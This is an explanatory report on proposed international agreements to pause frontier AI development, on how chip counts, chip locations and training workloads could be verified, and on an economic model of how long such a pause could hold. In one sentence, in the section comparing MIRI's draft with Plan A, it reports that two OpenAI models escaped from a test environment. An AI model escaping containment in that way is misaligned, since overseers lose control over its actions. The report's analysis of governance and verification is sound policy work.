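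Governments would also have to agree on how to measure each capability, and developers would have a reason to train models that scored just below the line. Red lines are better suited to dangers that both governments already fear and can recognise, such as help with biological weapons, than to a general race in which each new model is only slightly more capable than the last.

### A joint international project

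If rivalry makes developers careless, states could merge their efforts. The people running a single international project could decide how much to spend on safety without worrying about being overtaken, while other developers remained under limits. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which merging teams usually reduces the danger.

Finke sees two political obstacles to a joint AI project. A successful project might become more powerful than any of the states that created it, so few governments would have reason to want one. And any country whose participation was essential could block the project by refusing to join. The Baruch Plan failed even though only one country had the bomb. The project would also have to absorb or restrain companies worth enormous sums.

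Merging alone would not make AI safe, either. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including any international body, yet knows how to align superintelligence. They would accept a carefully monitored global project as one of the conditions for ending a halt, but not as a replacement for the halt. Plan A keeps many companies in many countries, which spreads power more widely but preserves some of the competition.

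### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another by threatening to disrupt any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt and Wang had earlier urged Washington to compete harder with China.

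A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to attempt a breakthrough alone. The threat of sabotage doesn't require a treaty or trust. It would not work against terrorists, so the strategy also aims to keep advanced chips away from them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the strategy, argues that governments will want one another to keep track of their chips, just as the United States wants Russia to know where its own nuclear material is.

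Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas the warning that a rival was close to superintelligence would come from experts who often disagree, as noted in the critique of Plan A's similar mechanism. A government might attack an ordinary data centre by mistake, or wait until it was too late. Either side might also respond to limited sabotage by escalating. MAIM deters a bid for dominance by one state, so it does little to prevent two states from approaching superintelligence together and losing control of it.

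Both detailed plans depend on deterrence, so it is only partly an alternative to agreements. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes compute destruction as a version of MAIM, and MIRI's Article XII would authorise much the same threat. The agreements add limits that both sides know in advance and inspections that could reveal a violation early, which would make a mistaken attack less likely. A government that expects to rely on such threats therefore has a reason to want an agreement too.

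### What each proposal has to assume

| Proposal | About the danger | About timing |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Superintelligence could cause extinction, and nobody knows how close it is | Governments act before AI can do much AI research |
| Plan A | Guards can contain expert-level models but not superintelligence | No disaster comes before 2029, and researchers can solve alignment by about 2040 |
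| Finke's agreement | Experts can eventually agree on what makes AI safe enough | They do so within five to seven years |
| Red lines | The dangerous capabilities are few and easy to recognise | Tests find them before they cause harm |
| Joint project | Rivalry is the main source of danger | States merge their efforts before one of them is about to win |
| MAIM | One state's dominance is the main danger | Rivals notice the attempt in time to disrupt it |

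MIRI and the AI Futures Project both fear that AI will escape human control, but they disagree mainly about where to stop. Plan A would let development continue until AI matches the best human experts, then use that AI to work out how to build something safer. Scher and colleagues consider this risky, because early human-level AI might be neither aligned nor controllable, and might not be able to solve the problem quickly. They would stop before AI could automate AI research. The drawback is that human researchers would have to solve alignment with roughly today's tools, which is partly why MIRI expects a halt to last for decades.

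Nobody has tried to contain a system as capable as Plan A's, so the evidence can't settle this. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, which is a reason not to assume that containment will be easy, although Plan A's data centres would be much better guarded. Kokotajlo is not certain either. After publication, he wrote that Plan S, a near-total pause of unspecified length included in Plan A's supplements, "might even be better than Plan A".

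## Whether compliance could be verified

If two governments agreed to stop, each would want proof that the other had. Inspectors would have to find out how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, what they are running, and whether anyone is still doing forbidden research. These questions get harder in roughly that order, because factories record how many chips they make, while a new training method can exist in one person's head.

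*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI. Three would monitor the hardware, using security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and outside sensors such as power meters. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, would cover the people who use it. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident about projects that use thousands of chips for months. But they expect that cheats could get round the hardware methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

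| Question | Method | How far it had got by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips? | Sales and shipping records | In use for export controls |
| | A register of every chip and its owner | Described |
| Where are they? | Site visits | In use for export controls |
| | Location reports from the chips themselves | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| | Recalling random chips at short notice | Described |
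| What are they running? | Readings from sensors inside the chip | Prototype, on nine chip models |
| | A power probe on the chip's cable | Prototype, on one chip |
| | A power meter for a whole data centre | Simulation |
| | Recording traffic and re-running samples of work | Described |
| Is banned research continuing? | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | In use in other fields |
| | AI review of developers' code | Described, though similar tools look for bugs |

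### How many chips exist

So few factories make advanced AI chips that inspectors could count new chips at the factory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers this much easier than finding chips already on the market.

The usual way to trace exported AI chips is to follow the paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor would do this for a random sample of chips. The auditor checks that the export licence, the invoice and the buyer's statement agree about who is buying, how many, and for what purpose, then uses carriers' tracking data and warehouse records to check whether the chips arrived. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and chips become harder to trace once they pass from a few big distributors to many small resellers. They suggest a central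 register of serial numbers and owners, which the American export-control agency, BIS, would have to create. Under an international agreement, each country would also declare its stock of chips, and inspectors could compare the declaration with the factories' records.

To show how accurate the count would have to be, this example uses a national stock of 879,000 chips. That is the number of advanced chips the United States had approved for sale to China by May 2026, though very few of them had shipped by July. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. The last column of the table uses a stock five times as large because the United States had about five times China's share of the computing power in large clusters, according to Epoch AI's 2025 data.

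| Share of chips the count misses | Missing from 879,000 | Missing from 4.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,400 | 22,000 |
| 1.5% | 13,200 | 66,000 |
| 5% | 44,000 | 220,000 |
| 12% | 105,000 | 528,000 |

Plan A expects to miss 1.5 percent of chips. Even in the smaller stock, the missing chips would be enough for a frontier training run by Barnett's lower figure. If the 13,200 missing chips were H200s in one place, they could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in just over two days and repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in about nine. Repeating Grok 4's training would take them three years. The same error could therefore be tolerable in an agreement that bans only the largest training runs but ruinous in one with a limit as low as MIRI's.

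Some missing chips will have broken rather than been hidden. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 advanced chips each year. At that rate, a country with 879,000 chips would replace almost 4,000 a year. Inspectors would need to see the broken chips, because a government could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

### Where the chips are

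Before a site visit, the company sends inspectors its licences, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. The inspectors count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers against the records, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald consider such visits effective but too expensive to be routine.

Visits can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced equipment already sent to China with dummy servers that had copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines work, in addition to reading their labels. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake now that AI can generate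 live video, so the auditor has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

An auditor could instead recall chips at random. The owner of a chosen chip would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which would be hard to do if the chip were in another country. If 1.5 percent of the registered chips had gone missing, a random recall of 200 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Recalls could not detect chips that were never registered.

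The method closest to wide use checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of under 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is trivial for a company like Nvidia.

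Developers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that its own tool for confirming chips' identity and location covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

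Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would accept site inspections, company statements or timed signals as verification. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia worries about losing overseas customers' trust, a commercial objection that seems more serious than the technical one.

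Timed signals reveal nothing about a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, and a determined owner could interfere with the network or the servers. The servers' recorded locations may also be wrong. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which one of 169 measuring points gave a physically impossible reading because its registered location was wrong. Comparison with the other points exposed the error.

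An owner might also extract a chip's secret key and leave a decoy to answer in its place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences that affect how its parts race one another in a calculation. They tested 24 H200s and identified the right one 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two runs. The results are promising, but the method is still far from a national system. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of only 1 percent would create 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometres.

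All these tools come from export control, in which an American company or agency checks on a foreign customer. An agreement with China would need tools that both governments trusted and that worked on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. It would also have to separate checking from punishment. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a special chip that could both report a device outside its permitted area and act against it. That could help stop smuggling, but no government would willingly give a rival the power to shut down its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of such a power.

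### What the chips are running

MIRI's draft would limit training but not the use of existing models, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. Researchers have tried to distinguish them at three different distances from the chip.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. These readings contain none of the model's code or data. But whoever runs the data centre controls the software that reports them, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware.

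An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Training is recognisable from the changes in power use when the chip periodically updates the model's internal numbers.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) moved the meter outside, to the electricity supply of a whole data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This gives the building's electricity use a rhythm that their software can follow even when the pace changes.

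| Study | Evidence | Without disguise | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centres | Caught at least 96%, with 1% false alarms | Caught at least 87% over a day |

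False alarms matter as much as missed violations. If each five-minute reading had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a compliant data centre would set off about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine a day's readings, which lowers the chance to 0.1 percent per day. An inspectorate monitoring 500 data centres would still get a false alarm about every two days, but it could investigate that many.

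Hiding training also wastes compute. In small-scale tests, the disguise that best fooled the data-centre meter increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent, so a cheat with 10,000 chips would get the work of roughly 2,700 to 5,200. But nobody has tried these methods on a real frontier data centre whose owner was determined to deceive, and other work with a regular rhythm can also trigger the meter.

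Evidence that a cluster is training doesn't show whether the training is allowed. Checking that would require the operator to declare each job. A recording device would log the data going in and out of the cluster, so that the operator could not change its account later. Computers that both governments trusted would then re-run random pieces of the job to see whether the results matched, and power meters would show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the work the chips had done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the recorder. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop the trusted computers, tamper-proof enclosures and ways to analyse the recordings.

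The difference between training and use may also matter less in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart, and that models already gain ability from more computation while they answer. If monitoring failed altogether, Barnett suggests as a last resort that states switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would be easy to check, but everyone would lose the use of the AI they already had.

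### Whether forbidden research continues

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how inspectors could enforce the research bans in the MIRI draft. Large training projects need a lot of hardware, which inspectors can look for, but research often needs very little. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft requires inspection only of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, so such research could continue without breaking the hardware limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world.

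Some facts make verification easier. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big clusters to test them. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to keep track of. Most people also obey the law, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher admits the guess has little support, and the law would not deter a state-run project.

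Scher lists 28 possible measures, including five that would make violations less likely but don't really verify compliance. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would work best for secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers anonymity, money, and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do with staff at chemical plants. That convention also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has done so since it took effect almost 30 years ago, so the right may be a weak deterrent.

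Known developers would face closer supervision. An AI system would read their code and experiment logs and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Inspectors might also work full time inside the companies, as they have in every American nuclear power station since 1978. Scher particularly favours checking every training run on monitored clusters for new methods. Someone who invented a banned method on a few hidden chips would want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors could catch it.

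Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge, because inspectors can check chips and code only at sites they know about. Automated research would make this worse, because a secret project now needs skilled people, any of whom might talk, while an automated one would need mainly chips. Whistleblowers and interviews, which are ready to use now, could then lose much of their value. AI systems would be easier to monitor in one respect, since reading a model's output raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading an employee's messages. Scher remains unsure how well any of this would work.

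### How the task gets harder

Barnett, Scher's colleague at MIRI, asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments that decided to restrain AI later would still be able to. Better algorithms are one of the main threats to that ability because they reduce the compute a developer needs. MIRI's draft assumed about a threefold reduction each year, but Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, in two years it would need about 1,100 at the slow rate and three at the fast one. With a stock of 879,000 chips, inspectors could miss about 1.1 percent today before leaving enough for such a model. In two years they could miss only 0.13 percent at the slow rate, and at the fast rate counting chips would be pointless.

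Dispersed hardware also makes counting harder. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more owners and countries. Researchers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites, which could let a developer combine clusters that were each too small to need monitoring. Governments could respond by lowering the size at which clusters must be monitored, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each of these measures would intrude on more people or leave a capable cheat a way around it.

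Once a dangerous model existed, a government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove that it had. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive, and training normally produces many copies. A hidden copy could also run on a few chips, even if the model took 10,000 to train.

Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could undo each one.

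| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI; the creation of dangerous models; their release; the release of AI that can survive without people |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training across many sites; failed research bans; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' influence; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

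Governments could reverse their refusal of inspections, the main political obstacle today, but they could hardly ever undo algorithms and models that already exist. A president can agree to inspections within a week, but by the time one does, inspections might no longer be enough to verify compliance.

Barnett therefore wants governments to track existing chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, and pay for better monitoring now, and calls the costs relatively small. Other countries might disagree about the costs. One recommendation is to limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to find but increase the dependence on American suppliers that many countries want to escape. Barnett concedes that nobody can say when it will be too late. This uncertainty is a reason to start early with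 cheap measures, such as a register of new chips, but governments could also use it to justify almost any restriction.

### Inspection and secrecy

Inspections meant to detect cheating can also reveal secrets, and AI monitors differ greatly in how much they reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models, and even users' text. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second might therefore be useful to spies as well as inspectors. The data-centre meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose needs only a few readings a second and measures thousands of chips at once, so it should reveal much less, but it also can't identify which model is being trained.

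Baker and colleagues propose reducing the danger by monitoring only large-scale computing, having both sides examine the equipment, and analysing the data confidentially. A government would then have to trust that its rival had not hidden anything in the equipment. China already objects to location checks on American chips, so it would probably want to help design and build any monitor installed in its data centres.

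Compliance would be even harder to verify at military sites. Barnett expects some states to refuse access to data centres on their bases, and every refusal leaves room for a hidden cluster. Satellite images, electricity supplies and purchase records could reduce the uncertainty without a visit. But even a list of locations is sensitive while strategists discuss destroying one another's data centres, because it could be used to choose targets.

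Verification could also harm people who have broken no agreement. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Monitoring software on researchers' computers would be a serious intrusion in any country, and government critics would have particular reason to fear it.

### Whether imperfect checks would be enough

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check people can evade can still be useful if it makes evasion more expensive. This is a good argument about smuggling, where every chip stopped is a gain, but it is less reassuring about an agreement that one successful violation could ruin.

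For such an agreement, the better argument is that inspectors only have to catch a violation within the response window, the time a state has to act before its rival's gain becomes decisive. If all the methods together have a 20 percent chance each month of exposing a secret programme, the cumulative chance passes 50 percent after just over three months and reaches 93 percent after a year. At that rate, the 13,200 missing chips would almost certainly be discovered during the three years they would need to repeat Grok 4's training, but would have only about a 6 percent chance of discovery in the nine days they would need to repeat Kimi K2 Thinking's.

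Early detection is realistic as long as dangerous models take many chips and many months to train. A violator who wanted to finish sooner would have to hide more chips, which would raise the chance of discovery each month. Better algorithms weaken this argument because they shorten training without requiring more chips that inspectors could find.

Using several verification methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 88 percent. But power meters, code reviews and location signals all depend on knowing about the data centre, so one well-hidden site could escape all three. The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting known facilities in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. It later began to combine inspections with a wider range of information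 about each country. An AI inspectorate would need to do this from the start, using intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to help find undeclared sites.

Early evidence is also likely to be weak, perhaps an unexplained power reading or a claim by one anonymous engineer. As with MAIM, a government might then attack by mistake or wait too long. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on what they are entitled to do after a suspicious finding, starting with a site visit within days.

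## A model of how long a pause agreement could hold

Inspectors have to catch a violation within the response window, but that window can shrink even while both sides keep the agreement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which neither country's AI improves and the gap between them stays the same. Their stocks of chips keep growing, though, so a country that cheats in the second year can advance faster than one that cheats in the first. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. That number depends on payoffs Gan chose, so it is less informative than the reasons the window shrinks.

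### A leader and a follower

The model has a leader and a follower, which could stand for the United States and China. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0, with the follower six months behind. The leader's progress follows this equation:

rate of change of F = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the leader's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. φ(F) measures how much the AI itself speeds up research, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Gan sets ε at ½, so four times the compute makes progress only twice as fast. With half its compute on capability research, the leader takes 18 months to get from F = 0 to F = 1 and covers the second half of that range in the last three months.

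The follower, whose capability is B, has two sources of progress:

rate of change of B = own research + δ(F − B)

The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion. Its research speeds up as its compute and capability grow. Diffusion is what the follower learns from the leader, for instance by copying the leader's algorithms or distilling its models. Each month diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, so it helps most when the follower is far behind.

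### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Suppose the follower is six points behind and gains one point a month, of which 0.8 comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If its speed stayed constant, it would catch a halted leader in six months. But diffusion fades as the gap closes. After six months the follower is still 1.9 points behind and gaining only 0.45 points a month, and it needs about 12 months to draw level. The general formula, if own research stays constant, is

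catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. In this example u is 4 and δ is 0.133.

In Gan's full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan did not measure that share but calculated it from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. In the constant-research version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94 percent if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

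The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post that estimated the American lead at four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress relies on American models and algorithms. If Chinese developers rely on them less than the post assumes, China would catch up sooner.

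### What monitoring has to achieve

The two countries then play a prisoner's dilemma with inspections. Each values survival at 1 and control over AI at another 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither develops its AI further, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

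| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond (T) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which turns the breakout into a race. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting is worth only 0.6.

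Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The programme then has a chance of e^(−mw) of getting through the window undetected. A country will comply if

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

The left side is the average payoff from cheating. The condition rearranges to m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)], which is 0.383 with these payoffs. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed.

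The monitoring must also cost no more than either country gains from the agreement. A mutual pause is worth C − R, or 1.5, more than a race. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, it will pay for at most (C − R)/η. Gan sets η at 27, which allows 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ ξη/(C − R) = 6.89 months

This is the critical window. With less time than that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth.

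Monitoring that deters a breakout may still be poor at catching one. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, the required rate is 0.032 findings a month, so a secret programme would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it. The chance of exposure within the window is only 32 percent, which is enough to deter because a successful breakout gains 0.7 over compliance, while a cheat that is exposed loses 2.2. But if a government broke out anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time, and leaders who regard a rival's breakout as intolerable would be unlikely to accept those odds. Raising the chance of catching a breakout to 90 percent would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth.

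### How compute growth closes the gap between the conditions

The pause freezes the capability gap, so diffusion would help a cheating country equally in any month. Its own research would go faster in later months because it would have more compute. The leader's visible advantage therefore stays the same while the time a cheat would need to erase it falls. The last column of the table shows what each country gets from cooperating after subtracting the cost of monitoring, compared with 1.00 from a race.

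| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Net payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries could still deter a breakout but would rather race than bear the burden of doing so. A fixed inspection standard would fail for a similar reason. If the agreement required detection of cheating within ten months, that would be soon enough at the start, but a programme that began in month 12 would overtake the leader in 8.6 months.

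These figures assume that the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes one month, cooperation is workable only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, only until month 10.9. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start, because the critical window becomes 13.8 months and the follower needs only 12 to catch up. Halving the cost keeps cooperation workable through month 31.8, the end of the period the game covers. Gan's example is a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a follower that cheated could catch up.

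The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. This would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, without making a breakout more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month mutual pause from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent, or by about a third. Applying the same proportion to the game's 10 percent risk lowers it to 6.8 percent, shortens the critical window to 5.44 months and extends cooperation to month 25.5. This probably overstates the benefit, because it removes 3.2 percentage points of risk from the game, while the simulation removed only 0.7. Each point adds about two months of cooperation, so a cut of 0.7 points would add only a month and a half.

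### Plan A's five-year pause

All of these dates fall well before the end of Plan A's 60-month pause in frontier development. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Gan's equations imply that even if monitoring cost half as much, a five-year pause would stop being worthwhile after roughly three years. But Plan A differs from Gan's example in ways that could make that date much earlier or much later.

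Compute would grow more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's model, where it quadruples every year. Forethought quotes a supplement to Plan A in which the world's stock of compute grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040 (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude). If the follower still needs 12 months to catch up at the start, a rough calculation with Gan's equations suggests that the agreement could last about three years if compute doubles each year, and about eight if it grows by a factor of 1.3. To last five years at Gan's monitoring cost, the agreement would have to limit compute growth to around 50 percent a year.

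Monitoring might also be much cheaper than Gan assumes. In Gan's model, it initially uses up more than half of what each country gains from cooperating. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that Plan A's verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the agreement could last more than five years, but by the end monitors would have to expose a secret programme within two months on average. If governments took a month to restart development after such an exposure, the agreement would last only a little over four years.

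The cheating state in Gan's model uses its whole national programme. Plan A's inspectors would watch almost all of that hardware, and a project limited to hidden chips would need the decade or more estimated in *Introducing Plan A*. Gan's shorter windows are more relevant to a government that finds a way to misuse data centres it has already declared.

On the other hand, Plan A would make the two countries more alike by publishing AI research and letting others catch up with the leader. In its scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. Gan finds that similar rivals have less time to respond. If a follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so no agreement is possible at Gan's baseline cost. If the two are level, a secret advance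 puts the cheater ahead at once, and an agreement can work only if a lead must be at least 6.89 months to be decisive.

Forethought expects even shorter windows. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress five times as fast (Gan's equation implies about three times). In Plan A's scenario, compute grows a hundredfold by 2033, before the pause begins, so a burst that would have taken a year could take two weeks, too little time for monthly findings to be of any use.

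If Plan A's threat to destroy the new data centres worked, the extra compute would be no use to a cheat and the window would stop shrinking. But like Gan's threat to restart, it can work only if the injured country would rather carry it out than do nothing. Forethought doubts that it would. Carrying out the threat would, for example, reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

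Governments could instead stop the growth in compute. Forethought leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres while letting capability rise slowly through better software. In Gan's model, a pause with no growth in compute would keep its response window indefinitely. But software is easier to steal than chips, so Forethought's version would give hidden projects better software to steal.

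### When only one country slows down

A leading country can reduce the risk of catastrophe almost as much by pausing alone as by pausing together with its rival, but it cannot pause alone for long. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves the freed compute into safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent if both countries pause. The leader must then resume or the follower will overtake it, but a mutual pause can continue, and after 24 months it lowers the chance to 7 percent.

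The leader can also slow down without stopping. To stay ahead, it must move at least as fast as the follower's own research, which runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. If the leader uses 0.85 percent of its compute for capability research, it keeps its lead, although the follower is right behind it by the end. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

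Some domestic rules make the leader's own AI safer but raise the worldwide chance of catastrophe. The table gives that chance under two assumptions about what happens when the first country finishes developing its AI.

| Rule for the leader's companies | If the first to finish ends the danger | If the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month halt with safety research | 29% | 94% |
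| 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

If the leader had no rival, the cap on risk would lower its chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the older-models rule would lower it to 68 percent. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most powerful. A racing follower can then catch up, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at only half the leader's full-speed rate. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay more evenly over time.

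The AI Futures Project advises nearly the opposite. It considers a well-run cap on risk the ideal rule and objects to fixed shares because they gain most of their time early, while AI is still fairly weak. Much of the disagreement is about how the two countries would react to each other. The AI Futures Project thinks China might adopt similar rules, and that the United States could speed up again if China got close. In Gan's model, the follower races regardless of what the leader does, and the leader keeps its rule even as the follower catches up.

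The finding that these rules raise global risk also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone, perhaps by stopping the other's programme. If the other country carries on, racing is already so dangerous that the cap on risk makes no visible difference and the older-models rule helps only slightly. The fixed shares still do better than either. A rule that looks safest at home may not be safest for the world, so a government that restrains only its own companies has reason to start early, require safety research and watch how close its rival is getting.

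The leader could also try to slow its rival. Halving diffusion, for instance through better protection against theft and distillation, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Either change would give a later agreement a longer response window. However, the bargaining models discussed earlier suggest that a leader further ahead may see less reason to offer a deal.

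### How far to trust the dates

The 18-month development period and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe also come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" in a post it prepared in about a week. Gan acknowledges this and calls the calibration illustrative. No evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control.

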